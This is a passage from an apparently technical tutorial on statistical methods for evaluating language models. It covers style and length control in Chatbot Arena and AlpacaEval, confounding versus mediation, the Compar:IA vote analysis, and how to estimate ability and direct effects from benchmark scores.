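$$\ln\frac{\Pr(A\text{ wins})}{\Pr(B\text{ wins})}=r_A-r_B.$$

This is the Rasch equation with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty. As with Rasch abilities, the average is set by convention, often to 1,000 in arenas. Arenas also stretch the scale so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead then corresponds to 64% of the votes.

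Style control adds the differences between the two answers:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(A\text{ wins})}{\Pr(B\text{ wins})}=r_A-r_B+\sum_f\gamma_f\,\Delta_f.$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $f$, such as the number of bold passages, and $\gamma_f$ is the coefficient for that feature. The difference is usually measured in standard deviations. If the coefficient for length is 0.25 and two models have equal adjusted ratings, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time. When the answers match on every feature, only the ratings matter, so an adjusted rating predicts how a model would do against opponents whose answers had the same length and formatting as its own.

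### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In the AlpacaEval benchmark, each tested model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges every answer against one from a fixed baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. By construction, the baseline has a win rate of 50% against itself. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%.

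To correct for this, they modeled the log odds that model $m$ beats the baseline on instruction $x$ as

$$r_m+\phi_m\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\sigma}\right)+\psi_m d_x,$$

where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference, and $d_x$ measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline. The function tanh flattens out, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of three as almost 1. After fitting the equation, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted win probabilities over all instructions.

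With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo had win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. An older GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. Three open models tuned on preference data, all with longer answers than the baseline, each fell eight places.

Across 38 models, correcting the scores for length raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ratings from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for an improvement was only moderate ($p=0.07$). The increase suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored long answers more than people did. It doesn't show that the corrected scores measure capability better, because the human ratings could also depend on length.

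### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena adopted the idea in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the research group that then ran the platform, added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of the answer in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists in markdown, a simple markup language. Each feature enters as

$$\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B},$$

which LMSYS then standardized. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure, and answers of 520 and 500 tokens by only 0.02. AlpacaEval's formula treats these two differences as equal.

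The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Without length in the equation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. The table shows how four models' ranks changed.

| Model | Raw rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
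| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

In April 2025 LMArena (now Arena) added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer, which Gemini 2.0 Flash classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Arena reported that Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking while Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customized that version of Maverick "to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025).

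Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, but only 54% of the time. Arena attributes the negative answers' wins to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. A single coefficient can't represent the effect of tone, because the best tone depends on the prompt.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. But the size of style effects depends on the setting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the operators went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for answers based on web search, because style had different effects there. Huang and colleagues ran their own arena twice, with ten models trained by AI agents, and estimated length coefficients of 0.17 and 0.39. Their first estimate for lists was 0.29, more than nine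 times LMSYS's estimate.

### Why the style coefficients are identified

Suppose every answer from model $m$ had the same style $s_m$. The log odds would be

$$(r_A+\gamma s_A)-(r_B+\gamma s_B).$$

We could add $a\,s_m$ to each model's rating and subtract $a$ from $\gamma$ without changing any prediction. This is the same swap between ability and direct effects as before, with all loadings equal to 1. It stops working once a model's style varies across its answers, because the model's single rating can't offset differences among them.

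Suppose model A wins 62% of its battles with model B when its answer is one standard deviation longer, and 56% when the answers are equally long. The log odds of A winning are about 0.5 and 0.25. A's lead after adjusting for length is the log odds at equal length, 0.25, and the coefficient for length is the difference between the two log odds, also 0.25. If A's answers were always one standard deviation longer, we would see only the 62% and couldn't tell how much of the 0.5 came from length.

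*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models have recognizable formatting habits, but the amount of markdown a model uses also varies from answer to answer. Because of this variation, the equation has a unique best fit when there are thousands of votes, without anchor items or the assumption that most direct effects are zero.

But the equation also assumes that a model's long answers are no better or worse in content than its short ones. The content does vary. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had a language model grade the accuracy of more than 250,000 Arena answers. Differences between models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variance, and the rest came from variation among answers from the same model and errors by the grader. If a model writes more when it knows more, the coefficient for length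 will include the value of that knowledge.

A little algebra shows what happens to the ratings. Let $\theta_m$ be the average quality of the content of model $m$'s answers and $\bar s_m$ their average style. When an answer's style is one unit above the model's average, let its content be better by $\gamma_c$. Let voters also reward each unit of style by $\gamma_s$ when the content stays the same, which makes $\gamma_s$ the direct effect of style. The regression then gives

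$$\gamma=\gamma_c+\gamma_s,\qquad r_m=\theta_m-\gamma_c\,\bar s_m.$$

The raw rating, from the equation without style terms, is roughly $\theta_m+\gamma_s\bar s_m$. It is too high for a heavily formatted model if voters reward formatting itself, while the adjusted rating is too low for such a model if formatting goes with better content. The votes determine only the sum of $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_s$.

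Suppose A's average style is one unit above B's, A leads by 0.2 in raw ratings, and $\gamma=0.3$. A then trails by 0.1 after adjustment. The true difference in content is $0.2-\gamma_s$, so A is better if $\gamma_s$ is below 0.2 and worse if it is above. With one style feature, and if neither part of $\gamma$ is negative, the true difference lies between the raw and adjusted differences. It can lie outside that range if a model writes longer answers to questions it gets wrong, because $\gamma_c$ is then negative.

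Dubois and colleagues showed that an adjusted score can be badly wrong. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where the original was much better than the baseline's answer and about as long. Nearly all the shortened answers were terrible, and the raw win rate was 3.7%. The length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. To discourage such manipulation, they added a penalty on the length coefficient, which reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

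### Confounder or mediator?

A confounder affects both the cause we are studying and the outcome. For example, the developer's budget confounds the effect of model size on scores because it affects both the model's size and the quality of its training data. A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome. If changing the model leads to longer answers, and longer answers win votes, then length mediates the model's effect on votes.

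Controlling for a variable removes a distortion from the estimated effect if the variable is a confounder, but removes part of the effect itself if it is a mediator. Someone choosing a chatbot for its users may want the score to reflect everything that makes people prefer its answers, including clear headings, while someone comparing how well models reason may not.

LMSYS calls length a confounder and hopes that the adjusted rating will better reflect a model's "intrinsic ability". But length doesn't determine which model answers a prompt, since Arena draws the models at random. Dubois and colleagues describe length more accurately as an undesirable mediator. They estimate what epidemiologists call a controlled direct effect, which here means the effect of replacing the baseline with the tested model while keeping answer length the same. (This is a direct effect of the model, whereas $\gamma_s$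 is a direct effect of style.)

Confounding affects the coefficient for length. In an example from LMSYS, writing out the steps makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more likely to be right, so a regression that leaves out the quality of the reasoning will overestimate the effect of length.

Arena also adjusts for some features that the answering model can't influence. In May 2026 it added a term for the advantage that the answer on the left had in one type of battle. Removing that advantage is uncontroversial, because an answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with the model's ability.

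The coefficient on style may be positive because voters are swayed by presentation regardless of content, in which case adjusting for style removes a bias. It may also be positive because better models write clearer and more complete answers, in which case the adjustment removes some of what makes them better. Both can be true at once, in any proportion.

Fradkin and colleagues tried to control for part of the content by including the accuracy grade in their equation. Among answers with the same grade and otherwise the same features, one that was a standard deviation longer still won 60% of the time. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain why long answers win, but they may also include things the user needed that an equally accurate short answer left out. Users also differed in whether they liked tables. An answer with a table won 54% of the time for a user with average tastes, but an estimated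 42% of users preferred the version without one.

They also found that models with higher benchmark scores do better in the votes, and that this advantage shrinks by about half when they adjust for the characteristics of the answers. Capable models thus seem to win partly because their answers are more accurate and better formatted, as we would expect if these characteristics mediate the effect of capability on votes.

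In Huang and colleagues' study, the DeepSeek-trained model started with a median answer of 61 tokens and a style-controlled rating 207 points below a reference model's. After its training agent saw the users' votes and trained it further, its median answer was 508 tokens and the gap was 35 points. If style control had removed everything that changes with length, longer answers alone couldn't have narrowed the gap. The model may have improved in other ways, but a very short answer can also lack substance, and correcting for length can't make up for that.

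### 137,293 French votes

In *What Wins a Vote?*, the most detailed study of these questions, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In each of these votes, the user chose a winner. They reconstructed the text each user could see when voting, because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote. Their main analysis of formatting covers 137,113 of the votes and 116 models.

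They first entered each formatting feature alone, then all five together, and finally added length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation difference in a feature. Every equation also includes the models' ratings.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
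| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

In an even match, 27% higher odds mean winning 56% of the time, and 11% higher odds mean winning 53%. The estimate for bold shrinks because bold text often occurs with headers, lists and length, so a feature entered alone gets credit for the effects of the others. The full model's smaller sample of 127,092 votes doesn't explain the drop, since the estimate on those same votes is +20.4% with only formatting in the equation. The 95% interval for bold in the full model runs from 8.8% to 13.6%. Length raised the odds by 8.3%, and variety of vocabulary raised them by 16.8%.

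Differences between models explain much of the raw pattern. When Zilinskas and colleagues left the ratings out of the full statistical model, the estimate for bold was +29.1%. So models that use a lot of bold also tend to win for other reasons, which the ratings account for.

The formatting adjustment moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. In the full model, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten or more ranks. The change in a model's rating after the formatting adjustment correlated at −0.98 with its average amount of formatting. This correlation isn't evidence for either reading, because the adjustment subtracts a multiple of each model's average style.

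If the adjustment removed only bias, we would expect it to make the ranking agree better with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, for the 38 models that appear in both. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after formatting control and 0.635 after full control. Formatting control changed the correlation by −0.014 (95% interval −0.079 to +0.054), so it could have made the agreement slightly better or slightly worse.

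Formatting control also gave a lower correlation on the other six benchmarks tested, but every interval included zero. Those comparisons involve only 10 to 32 models each, many of them the same, so they aren't six independent tests. With Arena's human ratings, formatting control gave slightly higher correlations than the raw ranking, but the intervals again included zero. Huang and colleagues also found little difference across their ten models, with a correlation between human ratings and benchmark progress of 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it.

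On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, style control made its largest changes, moving GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Neither model was among the 38 in the comparison, so the benchmarks can't show whether the adjusted order is more accurate either, though many people would find it more plausible.

The votes offer some evidence on whether voters reward formatting for its appearance or its usefulness. In the formatting-only equation, bold raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when users voted after one exchange, but by only 7.4% when they voted after several. Perhaps voters rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work, but users who continue a conversation may also differ in their prompts or goals. Code blocks helped on coding tasks (+13.1%) and hurt on writing tasks (−6.1%), which suggests that voters reward formatting where it is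 useful. This evidence is weak because it comes from an exploratory analysis that sorted prompts by keywords.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Given the algebra above, this is good advice, because how we divide the style coefficient between content and presentation matters much less for two models whose order is the same in both rankings.

### Changing the presentation and keeping the content

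An experiment could separate the two parts of the coefficient. An arena would prepare each answer with and without its markdown, keeping the words the same, and show each voter a randomly chosen version of each answer. Any difference between the versions' win rates would have to come from the formatting, so the experiment would estimate $\gamma_s$. Subtracting that estimate from the ordinary coefficient gives $\gamma_c$.

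For bold text, 19.0% higher odds correspond to a coefficient of about 0.17. If the experiment also gave 0.17 for the same amount of bold, the usual adjustment would be right. If it gave zero, bold text would merely accompany better content, and the arena shouldn't adjust for it. If it gave 0.05, the arena should subtract only about 30% of what it subtracts now.

Even then, someone would have to decide whether formatting that helps readers counts as quality. The experiment could help by testing how quickly and how well people understand each version. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest recording reading time and scrolling. They predict that if formatting works by guiding attention, the effect will be larger in single exchanges than in longer conversations.

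Length is harder to study in this way because a longer answer normally contains more information. An experimenter can lengthen an answer with padding, but voters may react quite differently to padding than to useful detail.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives examples in which GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred answer B to answer A, but preferred A once it had bold text or lists. These are selected cases, so they show that formatting can reverse a preference but not how often it does.

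*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the effect of length with two sets of answer pairs. In the first set of 50 pairs, one answer was a longer version of the other, with mostly filler added. In the second set of 25, one answer had been cut to about 40% of its length, which made it less complete. Claude slightly favored the shorter answer in the first set and chose the complete answer 96% of the time in the second. A judge that favored length itself would have chosen the longer answer in both sets.

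Reward models, which score answers during training, react to length in different ways. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested this with solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, rewritten to two to three times their length with the same final answer. One reward model picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct one was concise, but only 56.2% when it was verbose. Three others also did worse with verbose correct solutions, while a fifth model improved from 49.5% to 83.7%.

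People may respond differently from any of these judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that language model judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) comes closer to the experiment we need, because both people and models judged pairs of answers that differed in one rewritten feature. Reward models' preference rates differed from people's by about 15% for structured formatting and by more than 50% for vagueness and jargon. But the study was designed to find where models disagree with people, and a rewrite can change the content along with the style. It also didn't measure how much formatting contributes to arena ratings, which come from people voting on answers to their own prompts.

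LMSYS announced plans for randomized trials of length and markdown in 2024. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one.

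## How precisely an identified split can be estimated

An anchor item or a crossed design can make the split between ability and direct effects unique, but the estimates still come from a limited number of models and items. Their accuracy depends first on how strongly the feature correlates with ability.

### When the feature tracks ability

The easiest case is one in which we already know every model's ability. We can then regress the scores on ability and the feature, and the direct effect comes only from the part of the feature that ability doesn't predict. If the two have correlation $\rho$, that part is $1-\rho^2$ of the feature's variance. With $n$ models, a feature with variance 1 and noise variance $\sigma_j^2$ on benchmark $j$,

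$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_j)=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{n(1-\rho^2)}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the feature's variation is independent of ability. The variance of the estimate is then about 5.3 times as large as with an uncorrelated feature, and the standard error is 2.3 times as large. A hundred models give the same precision as nineteen would if the feature were uncorrelated with ability. The variance only doubles at Burnell's correlation of 0.70 between model size and the largest factor, but it rises fiftyfold at 0.99.

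Wang and colleagues write the same inflation factor as $1+\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is again the difference in ability associated with one unit of the feature and the remainder $\zeta$ has variance 1. They also prove that if the hidden factors are strong and the number of anchors keeps growing, in large samples we can estimate direct effects as accurately as if we had observed the factors. The same holds without anchors if the direct effects are sparse enough.

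With only a few anchors there is an extra cost. For one ability and one anchor $a$, their result becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_j)\approx\frac{1+\delta^2}{n}\left(\sigma_j^2+\frac{\lambda_j^2}{\lambda_a^2}\,\sigma_a^2\right).$$

The second term comes from the error in $\delta$. With one anchor that has the same loading and noise as the benchmark, this term doubles the variance. With $k$ such anchors, it multiplies the variance by $1 + 1/k$. The term also grows with the square of the benchmark's loading, so it can still matter with 30 anchors. If the benchmark's loading is three times the anchors', the term increases the variance by 30%.

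All the direct effects share this error. As with a wrong anchor, an estimate of $\delta$ that is too high by $e$ shifts each of them by $-\lambda_je$. In the four-benchmark example, the true $\delta$ was 0.8 and Benchmark 1 was the anchor. If sampling error raises the estimate to 0.9, the direct effects on the other three change from 0, 0 and 0.3 to −0.1, −0.05 and 0.1. Two benchmarks then appear to put large models at a disadvantage, and the real advantage on Benchmark 4 appears two-thirds smaller than it is. A reader who sees a separate error bar for each benchmark may take these results as independent evidence from three benchmarks, although a single error shifted them all. Analysts should therefore also publish the standard error of $\delta$ or the correlations between the errors in the direct effects.

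### Models that aren't separate observations

The formulas above treat the $n$ models as independent, but many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and warn that it inflates precision and pulls the estimated factors towards the structure of the dominant families.

Survey statisticians handle such dependence with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. For $n$ models in groups of $m$, with correlation $r$ between members of a group, it is

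$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied this idea to five language models that classified the same software packages. The variance of their combined votes was about three times what it would have been for independent models, so the five models were equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent evaluations.

Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 models, made up of 20 versions each of 50 base models, and let $r=0.8$. For a feature that all versions of a base share, such as size, the effective sample is about 62, and standard errors that ignore the grouping are too small by a factor of four. For a feature that differs between versions of one base, such as instruction tuning, we can compare the versions directly, and whatever they have in common cancels.

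The relevant $r$ is the correlation that remains after accounting for item difficulty and the known features, which most studies of correlated errors do not report. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used questions that call for rough numerical estimates and reported that 30 answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent ones. The errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.59, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. But if every model errs on the same items, the items' intercepts absorb much of that correlation, so it would be wrong to put 0.59 into the formula.

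*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides more relevant evidence because it compares pairs of models. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, two models that both missed a multiple-choice question gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for developer and architecture.

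Analysts can't identify every duplicate from names and documentation. On a second leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. An analyst can look for such pairs before fitting anything, keep only one model per base model as a check, and compute error bars by resampling whole groups of related models rather than individual models.

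### Ability scores contain error

Analysts who follow the two-step procedure use estimated abilities as if they had observed them. Write the estimated ability as $\hat\theta_i=\theta_i+u_i$, with an independent error $u_i$. Among models with the same feature value, the share of the variance in $\hat\theta$ that reflects real ability is

$$R=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\zeta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\zeta)+\operatorname{Var}(u)}.$$

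If we regress a benchmark's scores on $\hat\theta$ and the feature, the coefficient on ability comes out as $R\lambda_j$, which is too small, and the coefficient on the feature as

$$\beta_j+(1-R)\lambda_j\delta.$$

With $R=0.8$, $\lambda_j=1$, $\delta=0.8$ and a true direct effect of zero, the regression estimate of the direct effect is 0.16. The noisy score controls for only part of ability, so the feature's coefficient includes some of ability's effect. Adding models doesn't reduce this bias, because it depends on how well we measure each model's ability. For treatment effects, *Propensity score analysis with latent covariates* (2019) reduces the bias with an "inclusive" factor score, which uses the treatment and other observed variables as well as the test items. The benchmark equivalent would use the feature to estimate ability, so we would need a value of $\delta$ first.

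*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) derives how much measurement error shrinks the slope when ability is the only predictor. Analysts usually rescale estimated abilities to variance 1, which undoes some of the shrinkage. If true ability has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, the slope is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1.25}\approx0.89$, whereas the textbook formula for an unscaled predictor gives 0.8.

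The correction splits the items into two halves and estimates ability from each. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.64, it divides the slope by $\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$. It repeats this for many ways of splitting the items and takes the median. In simulations based on a political survey, the correction raised slopes by around 20% with 12 items and 35% with six, but made little difference with 30. So the problem is much more serious for someone with six benchmark totals than for someone with thousands of individual answers.

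When the regression also contains observed features, one half's score serves as the predictor and the other half's as an instrument, so only the variation the two halves share counts as ability. The coefficients on the observed features are then the direct effects we want and need no further correction. Both halves must exclude the item under study, and their errors must be independent. A template that a model handles badly violates this independence by lowering both scores together, so the halves correlate too strongly and the correction is too small.

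A popular remedy for noisy ability scores is to draw many plausible values for each model, run the regression on every draw and average the results, but this makes the estimate worse. In an example from Jerzak and Jessee, political knowledge measured by four questions predicted people's sense of a duty to vote with a slope of 0.42 before correction. The split-half correction gave 0.62 and joint estimation gave 0.67, but averaging over draws gave 0.20. The draws are made without using the outcome, and they add noise to scores that are already noisy.

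Measurement error also affects $\delta$ when we express it in standard deviations of ability. *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference* (Gilbert, 2025) shows that the standardized effect is multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability, the share of their variance that isn't error. With a reliability of 0.64, a true effect of 0.5 appears as 0.4. In Gilbert's simulations, this shrinkage mattered more than whether the scores weighted all items equally or by their loadings. Joint estimation avoids both problems if the statistical model is right.

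### The wrong response curve

Two variables interact when the size of one's effect depends on the other, as when a prompt template lowers strong models' scores more than weak models' scores. Some interactions exist only on one scale. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated observations in which two variables have purely additive effects on the logarithm of an outcome. The interaction is not significant in a regression for the logarithm, but it is significant in a regression for the outcome itself.

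Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) show in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* that linear models often produce false interactions when outcomes are scored right or wrong, or when scores pile up at a floor or ceiling. They cite a study of depression in which genetic risk seemed to matter more for people exposed to trauma. The interaction was significant in a linear model but absent in a logistic one.

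Switching to log odds isn't always enough for multiple-choice benchmarks, because ordinary log odds don't account for guessing, unlike the curves that Kearns and Cai and colleagues use. The following invented example has four answer options. A template lowers the index $\eta$ of both a strong and a weak model by exactly 1.0, and accuracy is $0.25+0.75/(1+e^{-\eta})$.

| Model | Index $\eta$, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Drop in ordinary log odds |
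|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.0, 0.0 | 79.8%, 62.5% | 0.86 |
| Weak | −1.5, −2.5 | 38.7%, 30.7% | 0.35 |

An analyst who doesn't account for guessing would conclude that the strong model is more than twice as sensitive to the template. Near the ceiling, percentages are misleading in the opposite direction.

A milder mistake may do little harm. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), which estimates ability from both accuracy and the length of a model's reasoning, tested its method on data generated with link functions other than the one it assumes. It compared rankings instead of raw values, since a wrong link typically rescales the parameters by an unknown constant and should leave their order intact. That is reassuring for a choice such as probit or logit, but it doesn't cover a guessing floor, which compresses only one end of the scale.

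### How many abilities?

If there are too few factors, an ability they leave out can show up as a direct effect, as the ability to keep track of long documents did in the earlier discussion of Benchmark 4.

Including too many factors may do less harm than including too few. Moon and Weidner (2015) prove in *Linear Regression for Panel with Unknown Number of Factors* that, under certain assumptions, extra factors don't change the large-sample distribution of the estimated coefficients on observed variables, as long as at least the true number of factors is included. This result is useful for a prompt feature whose value varies across both models and items, but not for model size, because a model's size is the same in every column of the table and an extra factor can absorb it.

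The usual rules for choosing the number of factors give very different results. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They kept factors that explained more variance than a single task, and required the factors together to explain 85% of the variance. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared two ways of answering the question on the same data, a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The snapshot covered 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, four of which were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. The main tests used only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

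In the structural test, Zhu used parallel analysis to check whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. This method keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than 95% of factors from random data of the same size. The first factor's eigenvalue was 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79, but the second's was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor was kept, so the test found no separate economic factor. Under the Bayesian information criterion, however, the best model had four factors.

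The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other 11, using either their plain average or three factors re-estimated in each training sample. With ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks coefficients, the average explained 77.1% of the variance and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the factors reduced mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error from using the plain average. The reduction was 0.038 when only one configuration was kept per base model, which left 89 models. It was 0.021 with two factors, 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five.

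The structural test found one dimension, while the predictive test favored several. Zhu explains that the tests have different thresholds, because a small second dimension can improve predictions without standing out from random data in a sample of 96. But the gain depended on the method. With random forests and gradient boosting, which fitted worse overall, using three factors instead of the average raised the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. Some of the gain may also come from better weights, since a regression on three factors can weight the benchmarks to suit the target, while the plain average weights them equally. A one-factor model fitted on its own would have been a useful comparison.

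The first factor's share of the common variance also depends on the scale. Converting the percentages to log odds raised that share from 74.5% to 91.8% in Zhu's data, whereas Kearns's conversion had lowered it. For a table of this size, it seems safest to estimate the direct effects with several different numbers of factors and report any effects that change materially.

### Why better predictions can't choose the split

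Held-out prediction can help determine the number of factors because different numbers lead to different predictions. But cross-validation under the same test conditions cannot show which split between ability and direct effects is right, because swapping one for the other leaves every prediction unchanged, including those for hidden scores and for new models of any given size. A penalized regression or a Bayesian model will still return a single split, but the penalty or prior determines which one.

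New test conditions can separate the two explanations if they change the direct effect without changing ability. In the four-benchmark example, a tenfold increase in size raises the Benchmark 1 score by 0.8. One explanation is that large models are more capable ($\delta=0.8$). Another is that they are equally capable ($\delta=0$) but better at producing answers that the grading program can read. People could regrade the stored answers for content, as suggested earlier for creating anchors. If the difference remains, the second explanation is wrong, and if it disappears, the first is wrong. If it falls to 0.5, then $\delta=0.5$, as long as size has no other direct effect on the regraded scores. Regrading wouldn't remove an advantage from having memorized more of the questions, for example, so the analyst still has to argue that no such advantage exists or count it as ability.

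### Reporting a range

When no such experiment is possible, the analyst should state the identifying assumption in a sentence that readers can dispute, such as "size has no direct effect on Benchmark 1", and then consider how wrong it could be. If the direct effect on Benchmark 1 could lie between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, then $\delta=(0.8-\beta_1)/1$ lies between 0.3 and 1.3. If there is good reason to limit the effect to $\pm0.1$, $\delta$ lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

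The table applies both ranges to three invented models, each with ability $\delta x+\zeta$. The small model has $x=0$ and $\zeta=0.5$, the medium one has $x=0.5$ and $\zeta=0.3$, and the large one has $x=1$ and $\zeta=0$.

| | $\delta$ from 0.3 to 1.3 | $\delta$ from 0.7 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Large minus small | −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Medium minus small | −0.05 to 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Large minus medium | −0.15 to 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
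| Rank of small | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| Rank of medium | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| Rank of large | 1 to 3 | 1 |

Apart from sampling error, the data identify the most capable model under the narrow range but not under the wide one. The gaps change steadily with $\delta$, so their extremes occur at the ends of the range. Ranks also have to be checked in between, because the medium model is second at both $\delta = 0.3$ and $\delta = 1.3$ but first between 0.4 and 0.6.

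Sampling error widens the range further. For each value of $\delta$, the analyst can compute a 95% interval for the gap by resampling groups of related models, and then report the lowest and highest limits across all the intervals. If the gap between the large and small models has a standard error of 0.1, the narrow range of 0.2 to 0.4 becomes roughly 0.0 to 0.6. Publishing both ranges is helpful because more data of the same kind would shrink only the added margin.

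The ranks of individual models are more informative than a correlation between whole rankings. Hardy and colleagues replaced leaderboard scores with estimates of general ability, adjusted for contributor and type of tuning. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the original, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1% remained in the top 1%.
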